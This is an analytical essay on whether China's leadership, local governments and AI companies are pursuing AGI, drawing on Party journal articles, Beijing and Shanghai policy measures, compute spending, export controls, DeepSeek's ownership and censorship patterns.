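The interview is also relevant to the translation dispute. In the version on the People's Daily website, the interviewer opens by contrasting people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with how they talk about superintelligence. Someone who treats the two as neighbouring stages probably means something close to AGI by 通用人工智能. This is one journalist's usage, but it appeared only two months before the five-year plan.

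*Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, which are authoritative, but it also prints articles by officials and scholars that do not necessarily state the leadership's position. In May 2026 it ran an article by Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state think tank on information technology, on the need to understand the AI frontier and the competition over it. Yu relayed Xi's statement that faster development of new-generation AI is a strategic question for China. In July the journal published a commentary on keeping technology a human tool, under the pen name Wen Ping. The difference in emphasis between these two articles does not necessarily mean that the leadership changed its own emphasis.

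Some readers therefore take the November warning as the journal's own view. Even so, editors at a Central Committee journal are unlikely to print a warning about human survival if they think the leadership would object. The article is good evidence that the subject is now acceptable in senior Party circles, but weaker evidence that Xi shares the fear. The case that he does would be much stronger if he repeated the warning in a speech or the State Council turned it into binding rules for labs.

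The article's warning that AI could threaten human survival is some evidence that Party theorists think superintelligence is possible and don't dismiss it as American hype. It doesn't show that officials expect superintelligence soon, because an official could approve the warning while thinking it possible in fifty years, or unlikely but terrible. In his 2018 lecture, Tan told legislators about a "devil camp" who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which is no reason to think China was racing to AGI at the time.

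We also can't infer from a leader's fear what that leader wants to do. Someone who believes that superintelligence could escape human control might try to build it first, hoping to control it, or might try to stop everyone from building it. *Qiushi* called for neither a slowdown nor a race.

The article's timing may be partly diplomatic, since it came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Qiushi* may have been preparing Party members for an agreement, or showing Washington that Beijing takes the danger seriously. China's record of the meeting is newer and more authoritative than the article, but it is short and adds little.

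### The documents compared

| Document | Issuer | Phrase | What it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | State Council | 通用人工智能, in a list of research topics | Some official interest in the theory of general AI | That AGI was a national goal |
| Study session, October 2018 | Xi and the Politburo | "uncharted zones" | Desire for frontier research | Any view on AGI |
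| Meeting readout, April 2023 | Politburo | "attach importance to" general AI | High-level attention after ChatGPT | Which meaning the Politburo intended |
| Study session, April 2025 | Xi and the Politburo | "win the advantage"; "application-oriented" | Desire to lead in AI and to use it widely | That Xi expects AGI, or rejects it |
| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | State Council | "revolutionary leap in productive forces" | Very high hopes for diffusion | That adoption targets are steps to AGI |
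| Five-year plan, March 2026 | National government | "explore development paths for" general AI | Long-term interest, probably in AGI | Urgency or a date |
| Essay, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, state security minister | Security as the "baseline requirement" | Fear that AI could weaken Party rule | Belief in AGI |
| Article, November 2026 | *Qiushi* | 智能爆发, "intelligence explosion" | Acceptance of existential risk as a subject for the Party press | Xi's own view, or a decision to race or slow down |

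## The Beijing and Shanghai measures on general AI

China's local governments have written much more about general AI than the Politburo has. The Politburo gave the subject a single clause in April 2023, and within weeks the city of Beijing issued a policy with 通用人工智能 (general AI) in its title. Local policies come with subsidies and application forms, so they can show how officials apply the term when they have to spend money on it.

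### Beijing's 21 clauses

Beijing's *Several Measures* on general AI date from May 2023. Beijing Municipal Government (2023) published a shortened English version that uses "AGI" throughout. The title also appears in the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2024), where CSET's translators used "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" instead.

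Clauses 1 to 3 concern compute. The city promised to draw on commercial cloud providers, build public computing centres and manage the clusters through one platform. Heide also read a companion plan, in which officials called the need for compute "urgent". They wanted Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing power, with extra capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

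Clauses 4 to 6 are about training data. The city wanted better collections of Chinese text, legal ways to trade data, and a platform where professionals could help label it. Clauses 7 to 10 cover research on large models, including more efficient training, tools for cleaning data, open platforms for evaluating models, and software that lets models run on different AI chips.

In Clause 11, which comes closest to a search for AGI, the city promises to work on the basic theory of AGI and on new paths towards it, through general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence.

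The next six clauses cover applications. Officials wanted AI to answer residents' questions about government services, help doctors diagnose patients, speed up research on drugs and materials, and help banks with risk control and customer support. They also wanted it to combine data from the sensors of self-driving cars and to support decisions about running the city.

The last four clauses are about regulation. The city offered to try lighter supervision in parts of Zhongguancun, its technology district, and to guide companies through security assessments and algorithm registration. It also promised stronger data protection and reviews of research ethics. Heide noticed an interest in "intent alignment", or getting a model to do what people intend.

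The English version uses "AGI" in two senses. Clause 15 is about applying "AGI technologies" in finance. Nobody had AGI in 2023, so the phrase must refer to large models or something like them. In clause 11 the city is still looking for ways to reach AGI, so the term must refer to something not yet built. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. That description fits clause 11, but most of the other clauses would make sense in a policy for chatbots.

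The measures were part of a broader city plan for 2023 to 2025. In its *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), the Beijing Municipal Government set up a task force and promised more money without naming a sum. Jin's *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (2023) reports a target for the core AI industry to grow by 10 per cent a year and reach 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) by 2025.

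### Shanghai's two policies

Shanghai's policy of October 2023 is about large models. The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) appears only twice in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023), once in the covering notice and once in a list of research topics. Yet its 11 measures closely resemble those in Beijing's policy, which has general AI in its title. They include a shared compute platform, an alliance to supply training data, an evaluation centre, applications in fields such as medicine, finance and driving, and help with regulation. Shanghai also offered to pay up to 10 per cent of the rent on compute used to develop large models.

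By April 2025, Shanghai was using the term prominently. In the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), officials invited companies and institutes to compete for projects in "new-generation general AI". They named five fields:

- Embodied intelligence, including robots' hands, joints, batteries and training data.
- Scientific intelligence, for tasks such as designing drugs and forecasting extreme weather.
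- Spatial intelligence, which covers three-dimensional virtual worlds and robot navigation.
- Swarm intelligence, for coordinating drones, factory equipment and city services.
- Brain-inspired intelligence, which might use less energy and forget less when it learns something new.

Johnson describes these as subfields of a "comprehensive AGI agenda". All five appear in Chinese discussions of how to reach AGI, and the commission called them priorities in the development of general AI. But the application form asks for a project in only one field, and applicants have to discuss combining technologies only if their project does so. They also choose their own goals for 2027 and have to explain the commercial value of their work. They don't have to show that a system is becoming more general, so a company could win with a better robot hand.

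Johnson also connects the notice with Xi's remarks to the Politburo that month. The commission dated the notice 17 April, about a week before state media reported the remarks, so it was not a response to them.

### Why cities use the same words

Vague national wording lets cities choose what to fund, but they still tend to act at similar times. Jin reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all issued AI policies at about the same time in 2023.

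Cities also compete for companies. In a 2023 draft, the Chengdu Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology proposed paying venture capital firms 2 per cent of their investment, up to 10 million yuan, if they brought in an AI company from elsewhere. Anhui, an inland province, held a general-AI competition with more than 300 teams. According to Johnson, some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province.

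Local officials also have reason to please the ministries by subsidising whatever the ministries are promoting that year. The industry ministry's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) normally let each province nominate up to 50 projects for a 2025 competition, but it allowed 20 more from six provinces and cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, that offered support of their own.

In this system, a fashionable label like "general AI" can cover almost anything. CCID (2025), a think tank for the electronics industry, measured the "general AI industry" by the market for large language models. In March 2025 Shenzhen announced a plan to seize the "strategic opportunity" of general AI. Its targets for 2026, as reproduced by the Chinese technology news site Laoyaoba, were more than 3,000 AI companies and more than ten unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion).

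Anhui used grander language, aiming to seize the "commanding heights" of general AI, according to its plan, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), posted by the Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau. Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) reported a target of 14,000 petaflops of AI compute by 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The province updated its support in August 2025, offering up to 1 million yuan for outstanding applications, according to the Anhui Provincial People's Government's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025).

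Inner Mongolia has cheap space for data centres and wants tenants for them. It held its 2023 general-AI contest in Ulanqab, where, Johnson notes, Apple and Huawei had invested. By May 2026 the region's officials were using the national government's newer slogan, "AI+". The Baotou Municipal People's Government's *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026) follows the State Council's AI+ opinions and a regional AI+ plan, and it mainly aims to upgrade local industry. Baotou and Ulanqab are different cities, so this doesn't prove that anyone dropped general AI, but it looks as if officials changed their wording to match the national government's.

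Still, some local policies are trials for the whole country, so it would be a mistake to dismiss local policies as imitation. Beijing's "new paths" of 2023 reappeared at the national level three years later. National policy also influences local policy. Beijing's city government issued its AI+ plan in July 2024, a year before the State Council's opinions, but it was already responding to a national slogan.

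### The case for an organised pursuit of AGI

The best evidence that some officials want AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Song-Chun Zhu returned from the United States in September 2020 to found it, more than two years before ChatGPT made general AI fashionable. Johnson says that the city and two national ministries supported the institute, and that its task was to build general intelligent agents with core human cognitive abilities. That goal is much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot.

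According to BIGAI's brochure, Zhu set up special general-AI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University created a state key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a wider training programme that Zhu had started. In 2024 the city's annual work report mentioned Tong Tong, BIGAI's virtual child. BIGAI already specialised in the "general intelligent agents" mentioned in clause 11, so the city was probably promising, at least in part, to continue work it already supported.

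In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) argue that China's effort is much larger. They describe two projects in Wuhan, in central China. In 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general-AI platform for industry and science. In 2022 Peking University opened an AI institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

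The simulator is a virtual society of millions of artificial people, based on data about individuals, groups and public services. Its developers say officials could use it to test policies, get early warnings of trouble and track how people move through large cities. They also expect the AI to become more capable by learning from human activity. As Hannas and colleagues explain it, the theory is a city-sized version of the self-improvement loop that Qian found in Chinese writing, with AI services in factories and city offices supplying the experience the AI learns from.

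If officials accept this theory, ordinary applications are part of the route to AGI. This is a good reply to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, who points out that the details of local policies are mostly about areas such as healthcare and urban management.

But it's hard to tell whether officials accept it. Even if AGI never arrived, a Party that worries about disorder would want a tool for predicting unrest, and a mayor would want AI in local factories. Hannas and colleagues cite a guide to AGI research from China's main science funding body as confirmation of state support for the simulator. The passage they quote calls for realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulator. The guide is better evidence that the state funds research under the heading of AGI.

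Hannas and colleagues also think the Wuhan project is intended for the whole country. They cite the slogan of one of its institutes, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", and note that Wuhan has hosted at least two earlier trials of national technology programmes. The earlier trials are more persuasive than the slogan. But they expect a national rollout only if the project succeeds or seems promising, so it may not spread beyond Wuhan.

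### Money, clusters, milestones and careers

Someone can think these policies are industrial subsidies under a popular label and still accept that BIGAI wants AGI. The disagreement is about how much of the wider effort shares that goal, and four kinds of evidence would help settle it.

Budgets are the most informative evidence so far. In 2025 Shanghai ran a basic research programme on "general AI large models" with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The whole first batch, 21 one-year projects, received 9.75 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025). The commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) offered 500,000 yuan a project for topics that included models able to evolve on their own. This sounds like a step towards recursive self-improvement, though one funded project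 on such models is for diagnosing brain disease. Three of the 21 projects study research policy and management or track other people's research.

That July, Shanghai offered 1 billion yuan in vouchers for compute, models and data as part of measures to expand the use of AI, about a hundred times as much as it offered through the research programme. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because companies can also use the compute vouchers to develop models, and Shanghai also funds basic AI research outside the programme.

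Beijing's figures give more support to the idea of a serious pursuit of AGI. A draft policy for Zhongguancun Science City proposed up to 300 million yuan a year for research on disruptive technologies, including new model architectures and brain-inspired AI, with up to 30 million for a single project. That could pay for real research, though the draft doesn't reserve the money for AGI. BIGAI's own budget would be better evidence than any of these sums.

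Individual clusters are smaller than the totals suggest. Hannas and colleagues say that Wuhan's capacity was due to reach 30 exaflops, or 30,000 petaflops, in 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip delivers about one petaflop at the precision normally used for training, so this would equal roughly 30,000 H100s if Wuhan's figures use the same measure. But several centres share that capacity, and the city's AI Computing Center had only 400 petaflops in September 2024, when it was serving about 300 companies. Shanghai's target for 2027 is 200 exaflops, with more than 70 per cent under Chinese control. However, officials planned to spread this capacity over at least five areas, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025).

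Small computing clusters are evidence against a race to AGI through ever larger language models, but they provide little evidence about BIGAI, which hopes to reach AGI with "small data, big tasks".

The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* calls embodied AI an important route to general AI, but its milestones mostly measure industrial success. The plan aims for at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale applications and more than 10,000 robots by 2027. It also seeks "major breakthroughs" in the systems that serve as a robot's brain, but gives no test for what would count as one.

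The results published since the first policies ended in 2025 are of the same kind. The Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission reports that 137 large models had completed official registration, which shows that companies were bringing products to market. It also mentions a new system that can link 2,000 GPUs, far fewer than the American clusters of early 2025 contained.

Wang (2026) reports that in January 2026 Beijing's city government announced a new target of more than 1 trillion yuan for its core AI industry within two years. If the industry only just reached the 300 billion yuan planned for 2025, it would have to grow by more than 80 per cent a year to meet the new target. Either the industry did much better than planned, or the city now counts more companies as AI companies, or the new target is very optimistic. None of these would show whether researchers in Beijing are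 closer to AGI.

The biggest gap in what is known is how the Party judges the officials responsible. Neither the English version of Beijing's measures nor Shanghai's two policies explain how superiors will assess the people who carry them out. A rule that tied promotion to progress on general AI would be strong evidence of an organised pursuit, especially if it set a demanding test of progress. The first indicator in Beijing's industrial plan for 2026 to 2030 is research and development spending, which should stay above 6 per cent of the city's economy. The city classes this target as expected rather than binding, and officials could meet it by funding battery or vaccine research.

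## What spending, chips and company behaviour show

China's spending on chips and data centres is a useful check on what its leaders and executives say about AGI, because it uses money and electricity that could have gone to something else. A government can promise to explore AGI without committing much of either. The check is imperfect because companies do most of the buying, and American export controls limit what they can buy.

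### How much China and the United States spend

The argument in early 2025 centred on three numbers, all of which appear in ChinaTalk's debate. The state-owned Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and Alibaba 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. The third was the 1,024 chips planned for each of the industry ministry's data centres.

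The Skeptic converted the two larger sums to yearly figures. The bank's money came to $28 billion a year, which had to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and data. OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $100 billion a year on Stargate, a single data-centre project. Alibaba's plan came to $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. The Skeptic also cited an earlier state AI "megaproject" that cost $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

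Chinese companies now spend far more than before. The table gives estimates by Moody's, the credit rating agency, and the International Energy Agency, as reported in Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by leading technology companies, 2026 | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion |
| The same, 2027 | $140–165 billion | Possibly close to $1 trillion |
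| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 28 gigawatts | 52 gigawatts |
| Expected data-centre capacity, 2030 | 67 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |

By these figures, American companies will spend about five times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. The difference in data-centre capacity looks smaller, but the gigawatt figures include ordinary data centres and don't account for the chips inside them. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed in January 2026 that American compute might be 10 to 100 times larger. He added that American labs put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

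Chinese tech companies' spending has risen steeply of late. Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). By the third quarter it was 81.4 billion, or 39 per cent of its revenue. 郑 (2026) reports in *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* that Tencent went from 58 billion yuan of net cash in June to 14 billion of net debt in September, partly because it was buying so much compute. Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan in two quarters, almost what its original plan implied for a whole year. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

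These sums weaken an older argument for doubting Chinese ambition. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* called AGI a "rare ambition" in China and cited a forecast that Alibaba would invest about 15 per cent of its revenue, compared with 21 per cent at three American rivals. Tencent's share has since risen well above 21 per cent, at least for one quarter.

But a company can borrow heavily to build data centres without expecting AGI. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI businesses and could later be used to train new models, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Alibaba attributed part of its spending increase to more expensive chip components and to the extra processors that AI agents need. Both explanations fit a company that expects many paying customers.

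State spending is much harder to add up, since it reaches companies through banks, pension funds, city governments and investment partnerships. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology industry that thrives on state-backed investment. As a rough comparison, the Bank of China's $28 billion a year is a fifth or less of what Moody's expects Chinese technology companies to spend in 2026. The bank's programme is only one of many, but the comparison suggests that commercial money pays for most frontier AI development in China, as it does in the United States. The spending totals are therefore better evidence of executives' aims than of the Politburo's.

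### Why pooled compute would matter

ChinaTalk and Chan both look for a more specific sign, which is the state gathering scarce chips into a few enormous clusters. On the scaling route to AGI, a developer trains one model on a very large number of closely connected chips. The same chips scattered across fifty cities can run chatbots and hospital software but can't easily train a frontier model together.

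Pooling compute would also be politically difficult, because Beijing would have to take it from companies with customers to serve and from provinces that had paid for their own data centres. It would be unlikely to do this for a technology it thought was decades away. China has a precedent in "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave it nuclear weapons and its first satellite. According to ChinaTalk, Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms but had not applied it to AGI by early 2025.

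The Skeptic pointed out at the time that China had added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. The chips went into smaller clusters instead, many of which stood partly idle. In February 2026, Chan still saw no pooling of chips into larger clusters.

In August 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, discussed integrating computing capacity with new power systems and communications networks. This sounds like an effort to make better use of idle data centres, in line with the national computing network in the five-year plan, though it could be an early step towards pooling compute. A network that lets a factory in one province rent spare chips in another would increase the compute China can use without concentrating any of it on AGI.

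Company behaviour in November also suggests that Beijing was not collecting chips for an emergency national project. Tencent told investors that it had assigned more compute to its models and services, and to renting out GPUs. Alibaba was selling compute to carmakers, robot makers, banks and biotechnology companies. If Beijing were collecting chips for such a project, it would have little reason to leave so many of them for hire.

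Huawei's allocation of its own chips is more telling, if the reports are accurate. Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses leaked minutes of the meeting. That was fewer than Huawei had sold to the bigger internet companies. Liang's explanation was that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips" elsewhere. Still, a state that wanted AGI first would presumably want the lab most devoted to AGI to be among the first to get chips.

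### Could export controls explain the small clusters?

China might also have small, dispersed clusters if its leaders badly wanted to race to AGI but couldn't get enough chips. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate makes this argument, and events in November 2026 gave it more support.

Chinese companies had been getting around the American ban on advanced chips by renting them in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department issued against this on 16 November. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips. Large ones also need a licence to offer Chinese customers substantial computing power, and exporters need one to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

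Chinese executives responded within days. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Lau admitted Tencent would now take longer to train its next Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A colleague expected little effect on Tencent's cloud business, because running existing models takes a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese-made chips. So the rule hurts training, the part of the business most relevant to AGI, but largely spares everyday applications. An outsider who saw Tencent launch products on time while its frontier model was delayed might mistake the delay for a lack of interest in frontier AI.

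Alibaba's response illustrates the problem even better. Eddie Wu has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. But after the rule came out, he said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building compute and its overall investment plan, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Six months earlier, he had suggested that the company might exceed its planned 380 billion yuan. If Alibaba does cut back, it will be because of limits on what it can buy, so the cut would not show that Wu has stopped believing in AGI.

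This confound matters, but it explains how many chips China has better than how it distributes them. A government racing to AGI with few chips would have more reason to concentrate them than one with plenty. Concentrating them is difficult in practice, because chips from different makers are hard to combine in a single training run and Beijing can't take control of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. But neither obstacle seems large enough to explain all the idle clusters inside China.

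When the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Chinese officials limited imports to protect the domestic chip industry, according to Brookings. This is the best available evidence of what Beijing wants, as opposed to what it can get, because Beijing chose the limit itself. A leader who expected AGI within two years would probably have bought every H200 on offer, while one who expected a contest lasting ten or twenty years might sensibly accept slower models now in exchange for independence later, and might also fear that Washington would cut off the supply again. The decision is therefore evidence against a race to AGI, though Beijing may still want AGI eventually.

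### What the founders want

Several heads of China's leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, usually to investors or at conferences, where ambition attracts money and staff. Liang's remarks in May deserve more weight than most, since he was speaking privately and seems to have been dismayed when they became public. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after comments attributed to him went viral in July.

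Liang called AGI the "main quest" and said the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources would go into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. State-owned Yicai reported in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* that he ranked this above maximising profit. He thinks the central unsolved problem is how to make models keep learning by themselves, and he admitted that his team doesn't yet know how. He called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence. He expects AI research to come to depend on "self-iteration", and the resulting systems to then work out how to operate in the physical world. This is close to the American theory of self-improvement and almost the reverse of the route through robots that Qian found in much Chinese writing.

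DeepSeek clearly concentrates its resources on AGI, but it is less clear that Liang thinks he is in a race. He expects America to keep its lead in capability for now and China to become the world's cheap supplier of AI. He said his researchers rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half their working hours. ChinaTalk's writers concluded that he doesn't sound like he is racing against time. They also suggest that a follower has reason to hope the race is long. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence*, Liang identified access to compute as the main gap between the two countries. His patience may therefore be partly due to a shortage he can't fix.

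Other executives have different timetables and motives. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI's founder, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In January he told an audience in Beijing that abandoning it would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. Zhipu's Tang Jie told the same audience that AGI requires sustained effort and offers no quick wins. He also warned that China's gap with America might be widening, despite the success of Chinese open models. Wu's interest is more commercial. He reasons that wages make up half of world GDP, so a company whose machines could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

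Work on self-improvement is becoming more common. According to Thompson, Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention. Chorzempa told him that some Chinese labs now discuss recursive self-improvement on their earnings calls. But testing automated researchers' ideas takes a lot of compute, and Lin's team had little left after serving customers. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, also sees a cultural obstacle. He told the January conference that Chinese researchers can reproduce a proven method within months but prefer to avoid problems that may have no solution, such as continual learning. DeepSeek is an exception, because Liang has made continual learning its priority.

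### When does a company's ambition become the state's?

As of August 2026, the Chinese state owned a tiny share of DeepSeek. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the government's main semiconductor fund would help lead a funding round of 70 billion yuan. But the round that closed in June raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 1 billion from a national fund for the AI industry, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*.

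Under the deal's unusual terms, other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, accept a five-year lock-up and give up voting rights. The national fund bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes these details to anonymous sources and says Reuters could not immediately verify them.

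For *Built and Owned* (2026), the commercial data firm WireScreen used the corporate registry to trace the shareholders of five Chinese AI companies back to their ultimate owners. It found that Liang held 81.6 per cent of DeepSeek and the state 0.28 per cent. The state's share is consistent with the reported deal, since 1 billion yuan at a valuation of about 330 billion buys 0.3 per cent. The state can't outvote Liang, but as the only outside investor with a vote, it may learn more about his plans than the others do.

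WireScreen's figures predate a second funding round in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, so the state may now own much more.

The size of a state stake can mislead, as it does with Moonshot. No government body is among its 13 direct shareholders, but WireScreen traced 18.1 per cent of its Beijing company to 18 government bodies, through funds and partnerships. The largest of these holders is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent, and others include Shenzhen's finance bureau and Yangzhou's city government. The state's traced share of Moonshot was about 65 times its share of DeepSeek, but pension managers and city officials probably invested for the returns or to attract business. WireScreen also warns that ownership is not the same as control, and its figures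 cover only the companies' Chinese operating businesses, not their holding companies abroad.

Shareholding is a poor test anyway, because the Party can pressure a company it doesn't own. A company's ambition becomes the state's when officials fund it specifically, prioritise it over other uses of scarce resources, or set a deadline for it. By that standard, DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI was still largely Liang's own in the summer of 2026. The national fund supplied about 2 per cent of the June round, and Huawei gave DeepSeek fewer chips than it gave larger companies. Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk interprets that remark as reassurance that he would manage their money carefully, and it would be unwise to read it as a description of Chinese policy.

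Some evidence points the other way. Liang told prospective investors in May that AGI came before profit, and the national fund invested the following month. Its managers must have known about that aim. Officials were at least willing to associate the state with a company pursuing AGI, and they may have reserved voting rights to have a say if it succeeded. But they may simply have wanted a share in the country's most famous AI company. An order to Huawei to put DeepSeek first would be much harder to explain that way.

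### Scientific papers and censorship

CSET examined scientific papers that Chinese researchers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022 to see whether China's stated interest in general AI had produced any research. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but the analysts found "a significant body of research" on technologies that could lead to AGI. The researchers worked at many institutions, with the largest concentration around Beijing. Foreign collaborators helped but were not the main drivers of the work.

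CSET's method is good at detecting empty boasts, because thousands of scientists can't easily fake years of research. It is less good at showing why they did that research. A scientist may study a precursor technology, such as brain-inspired computing, without aiming for AGI, and the same search would presumably find a lot of such work in the United States. The study period also ends in the year ChatGPT appeared, so the study misses almost everything Chinese labs have done since. And CSET set out to test an intention that it thought the State Council had announced in 2017, but the 2017 plan is weak evidence of that intention. The study supports the claim that Chinese scientists were working towards general AI, which few China specialists deny.

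Censorship might show what officials consider sensitive. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China starts to take AGI seriously in mid-2026, centralises its AI research and steals an American model. If Beijing already treated AGI as a national security issue, one might expect censors to block such forecasts, impose a uniform line on domestic discussion and issue an official account of China's progress.

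Researchers tested this by collecting nine Chinese articles, videos, blog posts and forum threads from the first few days after publication, with mixed results. People in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, even though the scenario includes a coup against the Party. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, reproduced the timeline with every reference to China removed. A video site's excerpt from an interview with two of the authors ended before the discussion of a race with China. But contributors to a forum thread with about 155,000 views argued freely about the rivalry and American chip controls, and one personal blogger described the theft and the centralisation in full.

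That pattern looks more like the work of nervous editors than a central order, but nine items from a few days are weak evidence. An editor might cut the passages on China because they mention espionage or rebellion, whatever the government thinks of AGI. Most of the posts also had few readers, and Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people. Even a thorough ban would have been ambiguous, since the Party could suppress talk of superintelligence either to hide a race or to prevent panic. Repeating the exercise regularly would make it more useful, because a sudden tightening would be easier to interpret than a single snapshot. *Qiushi*'s November 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion suggests that, if anything, the subject has become easier to discuss.

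### Does copying the leader show racing?

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already complained about the practice. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

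How much distillation helps is disputed. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan also thinks it is only part of the explanation, because Chinese labs publish technical reports with genuine innovations that American AI leaders recognise. DeepSeek, for instance, designed its V3.2 model to attend to only part of a long text at a time, which saves a lot of compute.

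The accusations are weak evidence of whether Chinese companies intend to race to AGI. A company trying to get there first would copy whatever it could to save compute for its own experiments, but a company content to follow would also copy, because that is the cheapest way to sell a good model at a low price. Distillation is also cheap compared with building a data centre, so it is weaker evidence of a company's commitment. Copying by six companies doesn't establish a state plan either, because each has its own commercial reasons to do it. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, but they would probably defend their companies whether or not they had any interest in AGI.

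How the companies use the compute they save by copying today's models would be more informative. A lab that put it into unproven methods would be trying to overtake the Americans, as Liang seems to be, while one that used it to serve more customers would be following them. Most of the evidence from Alibaba and Tencent is consistent with following the Americans, but both were short of chips when they decided how to use their compute.

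## What China specialists tend to miss

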